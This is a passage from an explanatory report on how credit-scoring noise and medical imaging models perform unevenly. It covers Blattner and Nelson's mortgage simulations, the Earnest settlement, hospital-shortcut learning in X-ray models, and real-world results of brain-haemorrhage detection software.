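| Logistic regression, 35 inputs | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 |
| XGBoost, 219 inputs | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

XGBoost was more accurate for both groups, but the gap between them barely changed, and neither correction made much difference. The results by income were similar.

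The remaining explanation for the accuracy gap is the data. The score is more accurate for applicants with more accounts on file. Its AUC was 0.72 for those with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It is also less accurate for people with a serious past default. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types by thickness, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Differences between groups in the mix of file types accounted for 46% of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants.

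The usual shorthand for this, "thin files", is a little misleading. Blattner and Nelson call a file thin if it has fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. By their figures, about 43% of minority applicants had thin files, compared with 30% of other applicants. Nearly all of that difference came from thin files that also contained a serious default, while thin files with no defaults were about equally common in the two groups.

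The other half of the gap is harder to explain. It was concentrated among people with clean records, so it concerns how well the data predict a first default. Adding payday-loan records to the models did not narrow the gap, so it does not seem to come from disadvantaged borrowers defaulting on payday loans that never reach the main credit bureaus. These borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any credit file, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, some of the noise would remain even if every borrower had a long credit history.

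### What noise does at a threshold

A sensible lender trusts a score less when it is noisy and relies more on what it knows about the applicant's group. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, the best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is a weighted average of the group's average and the applicant's own signals. With a single score it is

estimate = group average + w × (score − group average), where w = V / (V + N)

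V is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group, and N is the variance of the noise. As the score gets noisier, w shrinks and the estimate moves closer to the group average.

Suppose people with thick files and people with thin files both have an average creditworthiness of 620 points, with a standard deviation of 50. The noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 25 points for thick files and 50 for thin ones, so w is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. A lender approves anyone whose estimated creditworthiness is at least 660. Two applicants, one from each group, both have a true creditworthiness of 680, and both score 680.

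| | Thick file | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 680 | 680 |
| Lender's estimate | 620 + 0.8 × 60 = 668 | 620 + 0.5 × 60 = 650 |
| Decision | Approved | Refused |
| Score needed for approval | 670 | 700 |
| Share of group truly above 660 | 21% | 21% |
| Share of group approved | 19% | 13% |

The lender approves fewer people from one of two equally creditworthy groups, even though its calculations are correct and it has no ill will toward anyone. Dorst's *Bayesian Injustice* describes the same effect in university admissions, where a rational and unbiased committee admits equally qualified groups at different rates because one group's applications are less informative.

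A lender that took every score at face value would avoid this pull toward the average, but noise in the scores would still lead it to reject some good borrowers near the threshold. A borrower whose true score is 680 would score below 660 about 34% of the time with a thin file and 21% of the time with a thick one.

Noise can also help a group. If the threshold were 580, below the average, the pull toward the average would lift weak applicants' scores above it, and the lender would approve 87% of people with thin files and 81% of the rest. Noise hurts a group when its typical applicant falls below the threshold and helps when the typical applicant is above it. In the mortgage data, lenders approved 37% of minority applicants and 36% of low-income applicants, so the typical applicant in both groups fell below the threshold. They approved more than half of applicants in the comparison groups.

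Being refused a mortgage can also keep a borrower's credit file thin. The score was more accurate for people whose files included a mortgage, and someone who is turned down loses a chance to add one.

### What less noise would do to approvals

No one has tested the effect of giving these applicants better credit files, so Blattner and Nelson simulated it. They fitted their model of a lender to observed approval rates, scores and defaults. They then reduced the noise in each disadvantaged group's scores to the level of its comparison group, kept everyone's underlying risk the same, and let the lenders reset their thresholds to break even.

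Only the approval rates in the table's "as now" columns are observed. The other figures come from the model. "Wrongly refused" means people a lender would have approved if it had known their true probability of default.

| | Minority, as now | Minority, less noise | Low income, as now | Low income, less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Wrongly refused | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
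| Wrongly approved | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

For minority applicants, the correction removed almost half of the 17-point gap in approvals. For low-income applicants, it removed less than one point of an 18-point gap, and the rate of wrongful refusals went up. The paper's abstract says that equal accuracy could cut disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half, which is true only of approvals for minority applicants. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the natural experiment behind them was weak for that group.

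The simulation equalizes the noise completely. If some of the noise comes from unstable incomes, no credit bureau could equalize it completely, and the gain for minority applicants would be smaller than eight points.

A gap in approvals does not by itself show that anyone made an error. More than half of the gap remained after the noise was made equal for minority and other applicants. The model estimates that minority applicants have a higher average risk of default, which Blattner and Nelson connect to other disadvantages such as discrimination at work.

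They also looked for signs that lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard. If lenders did, minority borrowers who barely qualified for a loan should default less often than other borrowers who barely qualified. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The study treated these additional borrowers as the borderline ones and used the additional defaults to estimate how risky they were. Among people refinancing a mortgage, the estimated default rate was 6.9% for borderline minority borrowers and 6.3% for other borderline borrowers. This gives no sign of a higher standard, although the margins of error are wide enough to allow a difference of several percentage points. Similar default rates are also what one would expect if noise were the problem, since the lender in the worked example applied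 the same threshold to everybody.

### When a more accurate model helps some groups more

XGBoost raised AUC by about five points for both groups in Blattner and Nelson's test. AUC reflects only how well a model ranks borrowers, while borrowers care about whether their own predicted risk goes up or down, so the equal increase doesn't show that everyone benefits equally.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares two sets of default predictions for the same US mortgage borrowers, one from traditional statistical models and one from machine learning. Machine learning was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to it. When the economists fed the predictions into a simple model of a credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them.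 The study used real loans and defaults but simulated the interest rates.

A hypothetical example shows how a more accurate model can raise one group's average interest rate. A simple model assigns each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default. A more accurate model correctly separates them into 800 with a 5% risk and 200 with a 30% risk. The lower-risk set includes 680 of the 800 borrowers in group A and 120 of the 200 in group B. Average predicted risk therefore falls to 8.75% in group A and rises to 15% in group B. If interest rates follow predicted risk, group B pays more on average than before, even though most of its members pay less.

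Fuster and colleagues considered two ways in which better technology could have such an effect. A model might infer a borrower's race from other facts and use it as a hidden input, which they call triangulation. Or it might be flexible enough to capture relationships between the permitted inputs and default that a simpler formula misses. They attribute the changes mainly to flexibility. If they are right, keeping race out of the inputs would do little to prevent these changes.

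Fuster and colleagues also found that machine learning would help disadvantaged groups get mortgages. The same model could therefore narrow a gap in approvals while widening a gap in interest rates.

### Earnest: a settlement over a lender's own model

Both of these studies concern mortgage markets as a whole. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled a case about a single lender, Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. The office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) summarizes the allegations, and the settlement itself, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, gives the details. Earnest paid $2.5 million. It denied the allegations, on which no court ruled, and admitted no violation of the law.

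One allegation concerned the refinancing model, which until September 2017 used the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, and so to be refused or offered worse terms. The input resembles the pull toward the average in the worked example, but the average here is for people who went to the same college. It may well have helped to predict default. The settlement gives neither the model's AUC nor the number of applicants who were refused a loan because of the input.

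Another allegation concerned a rule that Earnest applied at the first stage, before assessing whether applicants could repay. Until June 2023, the rule automatically turned away applicants who were neither citizens nor holders of a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. A test of the model's accuracy on the applicants it scored would have left these people out.

The office also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, the legal term for when a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others. It alleged that Earnest also had not tested the effect of particular inputs or checked its human underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. Earnest agreed to test its models and automatic rules every year, drop the immigration rule, and stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a college's rank as inputs.

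### Would human underwriters do better?

Defenders of credit scoring reply that without a score, a fallible person would often make the decision instead. A formula at least weighs the same facts the same way for everyone, and an outsider can test it. The Earnest case offers some support for this view. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, until 2018 Earnest's underwriters could override the model without any written policy on when to do so. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount the model would not have given, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases.

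But Blattner and Nelson's simulations are evidence against using the score alone. When they removed all other information from the lenders' decisions, the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants, but only from 3.2% to 3.9% for non-minority applicants. The removed information included the loan-to-value ratio and the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as well as soft information, so the simulations cannot show how much of its benefit comes from human judgement.

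The Massachusetts office alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce the company's earlier refinancing decisions, including the arbitrary ones. Such a model can score well when tested against past decisions by repeating the underwriters' mistakes.

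## Hospital imaging, first case: X-ray models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

A model that reads X-rays can score well by learning a hospital's habits, much as a credit model can by repeating those of earlier underwriters. Hospitals send their sickest patients to particular scanners, and each scanner leaves traces in the image. A model that recognizes the scanner can therefore partly predict the disease without using the lungs or bones.

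The best-documented examples are research models from 2018 to 2020. Most were never used in patient care, and researchers built some of them only to study this problem. Their errors show how far a test-set score can fall when the images come from a different source, but not what happens to patients when doctors rely on such a model.

### Pneumonia detectors at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) draws on 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained convolutional neural networks, then the standard programs for recognizing images, to detect signs of pneumonia. They trained one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai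 images and one on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at NIH and at Mount Sinai for testing, and used the Indiana images only to test the networks on data from outside the hospitals used in training.

| Network fitted on | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai together | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
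| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Their lower AUCs in Indiana could be due to chance, because only 39 of the Indiana images had a pneumonia label. The AUC of the network trained on both hospitals fell from 0.931 at those hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana, a larger drop than chance would explain.

That drop would matter a great deal in a screening programme. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonias, the joint network flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the combined test. In Indiana, with the threshold again set to catch about 95%, it flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia, and only about one in 77 of all the patients it flagged had the disease.

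Yet the joint network also had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. Adding a second hospital's data may well have improved the model, even though it made the internal test score a much worse predictor of performance at a new hospital.

### How a hospital becomes a shortcut

The network scored 0.931 on the combined test but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images that made it up. The combined score was higher because radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Mount Sinai labels also counted pneumonias that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

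A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognize the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The images may differ because of how each hospital takes, processes or compresses them.

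Knowing the hospital helps a lot in predicting pneumonia when prevalence differs this much. The odds of pneumonia were about 0.52 to 1 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 to 1 at NIH, a ratio of 43. If a faint shadow on the lung multiplies the odds by five, the probability of pneumonia is 72% for an image from Mount Sinai and 6% for one from NIH. Taking the hospital into account this way is a correct use of Bayes' theorem as long as all the images come from these two hospitals.

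Training adjusts a network so that its outputs better match the recorded labels. A correct answer based on the token reduces the error as much as one based on the lung. The token is also easier to detect because it is sharp and bright, whereas signs of pneumonia can be subtle and the researchers had shrunk every image to 224 by 224 pixels.

The shortcut also raises the test score. In the combined test, roughly 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without came from NIH. So in about 74% of the pairs used to compute the AUC, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right. It gets fewer than 2% of pairs wrong and ties on the rest, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, which ignores the images themselves,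 and it scored 0.861.

The joint network used this shortcut but also had some ability to detect disease in the lungs. Its scores within each hospital were modest, so to reach 0.931 overall it must have correctly ordered about 98% of the pairs with one image from each hospital.

A random split of the same data cannot reveal any of this. It puts both hospitals into the fitting data and the test data in the same proportions and with the same prevalences, so the token is as predictive in one as in the other. A larger test set would only estimate the same misleading AUC more precisely. Keeping each patient's images on one side of the split, as Zech and colleagues did, doesn't help either, because a new Mount Sinai patient's X-ray still shows that it came from Mount Sinai.

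The hospitals differed in many ways besides prevalence, so the researchers isolated the effect of prevalence. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital and with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
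| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal, the internal test accurately predicted performance in Indiana. As the prevalences became more unequal, the network scored higher on the internal test, and the gap between that score and its Indiana result widened. The Indiana AUCs are too uncertain to show that the networks got worse there, but the internal scores clearly rose without a matching improvement in Indiana.

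Building a model for a single hospital may not avoid the problem. In a test on 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network identified without error whether each image came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. The researchers discovered only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

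### Hip fractures and the doctor's suspicion

An overlapping team looked for such shortcuts within one health system. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, took 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They tested whether a network could recover other facts from the image alone:

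- Five facts about the patient: age, sex, body mass index, whether the patient reported pain, and whether there had been a recent fall.
- Fourteen facts about the hospital's handling of the case, including the scanner's model and manufacturer, the department, the technician, the radiologist, the radiation dose, the priority of the order, the date, and the waiting times between order, scan and interpretation.

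The network did better than chance on all 19 variables. Its AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the manufacturer and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. The variables included day of the week, reduced to weekday or weekend, but apparently not time of day. The methods mention "time and date", but the published list does not include the hour of the scan, so the study does not show whether a network can recognize an X-ray taken at night.

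For fractures, the network's AUC was 0.78. A model that used only the facts about how each case was handled, and no image, reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. These facts presumably reflect the doctors' suspicions, since a doctor who expects a fracture will order the scan differently from one who is investigating an old ache.

Badgeley and colleagues tested how much the image network depended on such facts by building new test sets from the old one. They kept the 207 images with fractures and paired them with different selections of images without fractures. The false-alarm rates below come from the counts in an earlier version of the paper, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018).

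| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC | Non-fractures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 23% |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 | 34% |
| Similar on all patient facts | 0.67 | 45% |
| Similar on patient and handling facts | 0.52 | 63% |

The network caught about three quarters of the fractures in every version of the test. But when the comparison patients resembled the fracture patients in everything except the fracture, it also flagged most patients without fractures, and its AUC was indistinguishable from chance. A network that detected broken bone would have kept much of its score, because matching did not remove the fractures from the images. Matching only on age and sex, the most obvious precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

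This kind of shortcut can mislead a doctor even in the hospital where the model was built. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture, and the network has detected signs of the fall and raised its score to match. A doctor who treats the score as independent evidence and then adjusts for the fall counts it twice, multiplying the odds by nine. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines evidence in this way. The AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.84 compared with 0.86 for a model that took the overlap into account, but AUC would not reflect probabilities that had become too extreme.

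The network was fairly weak. The researchers had only 572 images with fractures to train it on, shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels and retrained only its last stage. They also applied the matching test to a stronger model from Adelaide, which later turned out to miss one in ten subtle fractures, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. The Adelaide developers had more images and a higher share of fractures, and they first cropped each image to the hip joint at high resolution, which removed the corners where tokens and text appear. Shortcuts are therefore not inevitable, but the test was also less strict for the Adelaide model because its records offered fewer facts to match on.

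### Chest drains, a shortcut found in every hospital

Testing at another hospital can expose a model that relies on the metal tokens in one hospital's X-rays, but it may miss a model that relies on chest drains, because doctors everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model that exploits common medical practice may do well in external tests and still be of little use.

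The collapsed-lung detector that did far worse on patients without a drain is an example of what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification, in which one label covers subgroups that differ in ways that matter to patients. The detector was trained on the same NIH archive as the pneumonia networks. Its precision was also lower for patients without a drain, at 0.60 compared with 0.90 for patients with one.

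A simple program also picked up signs of the pattern the radiologist had noticed. It grouped the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal measurements. A drain was visible in 17% of the images in the cluster where the network made many errors, and in 84% of those in the cluster where it made few. The method did not work as well on limb X-rays, so when it finds no problem, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

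### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many groups reported that they could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Few hospitals had large collections of COVID-19 X-rays, so the groups commonly took positive images from one source and negative images from another. Prevalence was then 100% in one source and 0% in the other, the most extreme form of the imbalance in the pneumonia experiment. A model that only recognizes the source gets a perfect score on such data.

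DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They combined 408 positive images from scientific articles and websites with the 112,120 pre-pandemic images in the NIH archive. For comparison, they assembled a second collection in which both positive and negative images came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

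DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first collection had an AUC of 0.992 on held-back images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images. For networks trained on the Spanish images, the AUC fell from 0.995 on held-back Spanish images to 0.70 on the first collection, so taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the positives came from several hospitals. A news article by the university's Allen School (2021) says that accuracy fell by half on the external images, but the figure that fell by about half was the AUC's margin over 0.5, the level of guessing.

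The researchers then edited images to see what the networks responded to. When they swapped the left-right markers in one pair of positive and negative images, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the prediction, because the positive images tended to show the shoulders higher.

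The gap between internal and external scores remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only those Spanish images on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check was needed because the lower external scores could have come from a difference in the tasks. Articles tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and perhaps normal-looking lungs. The gap also remained with simpler networks.

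Even the external AUC of 0.76 may be partly due to shortcuts. In both collections, patient position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way, and networks could recognize a patient's sex. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model can score higher in both by recognizing men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

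The audit tested hundreds of models that the team built itself, rather than the published ones. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* explains that the original developers had released instructions rather than finished models, so the team followed the same general recipe. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the published models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since laboratory tests were the usual way to diagnose COVID-19. Several hospitals installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

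Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports finding telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### Do newer models still use shortcuts?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many X-ray models learn shortcuts, such as recognizing the hospital instead of the disease. Developers now often start from a foundation model, which they fit once to a very large collection of images and then adapt to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in the foundation model can spread to all of those tasks.

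*RoentMod* (2025) tested several models with a program that edits an X-ray to add the signs of one disease. A model that recognizes each disease by its own signs should change its prediction for that disease and leave the others roughly unchanged. In every model tested, adding one disease shifted the predictions for the others. The shifts were smallest in Ark+, a foundation model, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding. The evidence is indirect, because the edited images are artificial and some of these diseases do occur together.

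The chest drain shortcut has also persisted. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found signs of it in MedCLIP, a model that links X-rays to the language of medical reports, and cites similar findings for related models. Checking for the shortcut takes extra work because public collections often don't record drains. For *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), researchers had to train a separate drain detector before they could run such a check on CheXpert, a large public archive.

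Some newer models fail in a cruder way. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models that take both images and text on yes-or-no questions about X-rays. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, answered "no" for all 432 images that showed a collapsed lung. Overall accuracy on the test's 6,048 questions, which covered various conditions, can hide this failure just as well as it hides a shortcut based on drains. These models are small and far from the strongest available in 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what the best ones can do.

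Researchers can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, a summary by the European Society of Radiology, describes how researchers made a collapsed-lung detector less dependent on drains by marking the location of the disease in the images used to fit it. A simpler method is to cover the text and markers. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports an experiment on 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands, in which a network fitted to the markers alone detected abnormal images with an AUC of 0.638. A network fitted to the images with the markers covered had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.844 of the network fitted to the original images. The original network evidently did not need the markers to score well, although maps of what influenced it had highlighted them in 89% of images.

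A model can stop relying on a shortcut and still miss many cases of the disease. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), AI coding agents built a model to detect collapsed lungs, following a clinician's specification, and tried to remove its dependence on drains. Images with drains went from 40% of its false alarms to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains made no difference. At its default threshold, the model still missed about a third of the collapsed lungs in images without a drain.

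## Hospital imaging, second case: brain-haemorrhage detectors by day and by night

Most of the X-ray models in the previous section never reached patients, but software that looks for bleeding on emergency head CT scans is sold commercially and used routinely. Hospitals have published what it caught, missed and wrongly flagged on tens of thousands of their own scans. A few have also split their results by time of day, which tests the common suggestion that such software does worse at night.

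### From the scanner to the reading queue

Radiologists work through a list of waiting scans. Bleeding inside the skull can be fatal if it is treated late, so the software is used mainly for triage. It examines each new scan and alerts the radiologist to those that seem to show blood.

*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues, 2021) describes how a product from the Israeli company Aidoc works. The program first rejects scans it can't judge, for instance because the patient moved too much. A neural network then searches the three-dimensional image for regions that might contain blood. A second stage classifies each region as a bleed or not, which removes some of the false alarms. If any suspicious region remains, the radiologist's workstation displays a notification and an image with the region marked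 in colour.

In some hospitals, the software only notifies the radiologist, who decides whether to open the scan early. In others, it moves flagged scans up the list. Either way, a radiologist eventually reads every scan. If the software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue, and the patient is harmed only if the delay matters or the radiologist also misses the bleed.

### Sensitivity and precision in use

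These detectors do well in published tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pooled 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%.

*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) covers a year of scans at Emory University in Atlanta. Of the 48,208 scans, 3,136 showed a bleed. The software caught 81.5% of these, well below its sensitivity of 93.6% when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for sale.

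Part of the difference may be a matter of threshold. Specificity was higher at Emory than in the clearance figures, 97.4% compared with 92.3%, and a higher threshold would produce exactly this exchange of missed bleeds for fewer false alarms. The diagnostic odds ratio is a rough way to compare two such results. It divides the odds of a flag for a scan with a bleed by the odds for a scan without one:

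diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

This is about 175 for the clearance figures and 165 for Emory, so the software may have separated the two kinds of scan almost as well at Emory as before.

The detector's measured sensitivity also depends on the labels. There were too many scans to reread (48,000), so a large language model, GPT-4o, extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports. In a check on 100 reports its specificity was 97%, so it sometimes recorded a bleed where the radiologist had reported none. If it made this mistake for only 0.5% of Emory's bleed-free scans, and the detector correctly didn't flag those scans, about 225 of the detector's 580 apparent misses would be labelling errors and its true sensitivity would be 88%.

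Other studies have tested different products on different patients. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) covers a service for US veterans whose radiologists read scans remotely. Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, studied patients with head injuries in Poitiers, France. Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, ran their study at a university hospital in Mardin, Turkey. Kundisch and colleagues used scans from a Berlin trauma centre and 17 linked hospitals.

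| Study | Scans | With a bleed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damar and colleagues | 375 | 62.7% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Mabit and colleagues | 682 | 14.4% | 88.8% | 92.1% | 65.4% |
| Chavoshi and colleagues | 48,208 | 6.5% | 81.5% | 97.4% | about 69% |
| Kundisch and colleagues | 4,946 | 5.4% | 87.6% | 98.1% | about 72% |
| *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* | 61,704 | 2.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 21.1% |

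The Berlin sensitivity is probably a little too high, because a specialist reviewed only the scans on which the software and the original report disagreed, so the count left out bleeds that both had missed.

Nearly four in five flags in the veterans' service were false alarms, partly because prevalence was low. With Berlin's sensitivity and specificity, 44% of flags would have been false alarms at the same prevalence. But the veterans' software flagged 7.9% of scans without a bleed, about four times the Berlin rate. Its accuracy was 91.7%, lower than the 97.3% it would have had by flagging nothing.

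### Which bleeds the software misses

At Emory, the software caught 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 millimetres but only 75.2% of small ones. It caught 93.6% of bleeds that had spread to several compartments of the head and 77.8% of those confined to one. It also caught 86.8% of fresh bleeds but only 66.8% of chronic ones. Since chronic bleeds are usually less urgent, the overall sensitivity of 81.5% somewhat understates how well the software works for triage.

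In Berlin, nearly half of the 33 missed bleeds lay directly under the skull. Health Imaging's *Algorithm’s ‘unexpected’ weakness raises larger concerns about AI’s potential in broader populations* reports that researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison found lower sensitivity and precision for the Aidoc product than earlier studies had, and worse results in patients who had previously had brain surgery.

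Missing a bleed does not necessarily harm the patient. A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon in Poitiers reviewed the 11 bleeds the software missed there and graded 10 of them low in severity. The eleventh patient spent four days under observation and went home without an operation. In Berlin, 29 patients with bleeds died in hospital, and the software missed the bleeds in 3 of them. The researchers had run it on stored scans, so these misses delayed nobody's treatment.

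### A decline after expansion to new hospitals

Flanders, a radiologist at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia, discussed a commercial haemorrhage detector at a workshop in April 2026. *Medical Imaging*, the slides for the talk, reports that the detector's performance "rapidly dropped after expansion to other hospitals" and that an investigation was pending. The slide gives no figures for the drop.

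Two publications describe the monitoring system behind the slide. *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)* (Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues, 2025) covers about 16,000 scans from 18 hospitals and 35 scanners. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals. Neither compares performance before and after the expansion, so the size of the decline is unknown.

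The second paper gives a reason for caution about any such decline. Its reference labels came from language models that read the radiologists' reports. For the same scans and the same detector, the Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.522 when GPT-4o alone supplied the labels and 0.571 when nine models voted. Two of the researchers read a sample of reports themselves, mostly ones where the detector and the language models disagreed, and found 14% too vague or incomplete to classify. Reports may be written differently at new hospitals, where the scanners and patients also differ, and a language model that misreads unfamiliar reports could make a detector look worse than it is. If bleeds are also rarer at the new hospitals, precision and the correlation coefficient would fall even with an unchanged detector.

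### Did reports come faster, and did patients do better?

The benefit of moving a scan up a queue depends on how long the queue is. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* measured how long scans at an academic hospital waited before a radiologist opened them. Unflagged outpatient scans waited an average of 674 minutes and flagged ones 70, although only 39 outpatient scans were flagged. For inpatients the averages were 390 and 352 minutes. Emergency scans showed no significant difference, with median waits of 16 minutes unflagged and 14 flagged. The software in Mardin took an average of 12 minutes to produce its answer, so it would save little time in a queue that short.

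A second study had a similar result for non-urgent scans. According to *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, the median time to a report fell from 512 to 19 minutes when software moved suspicious scans to the front of the list without alerting the radiologists. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, also found that reordering the list shortened the time to a report on scans with bleeds.

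Notification alone had less effect in a large prospective study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, compared a period when radiologists worked without the software with a later one when pop-ups alerted them to flagged scans. Reports on scans with bleeds took an average of 147 minutes without the software and 150 minutes with it. The radiologists already found nearly every bleed on their own, so even an excellent detector could add little. Their sensitivity was 98.6% without the software and 98.9% with it, a difference well within chance. Their specificity fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.3%.

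False alarms also take up radiologists' time. In the veterans' service, scans that the software wrongly flagged took 9 minutes 40 seconds to read, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for other scans without a bleed. Over 4,464 false flags, the extra minute adds up to about 77 hours in 14 months. The flags may not have caused all of that delay, since the calcium deposits and image artefacts that trigger false flags can also slow down a radiologist.

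*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists from a national teleradiology practice. Only 12 thought the tool's false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 7 said it shortened their reading time. Some complained that its results arrived after they had dictated the report.

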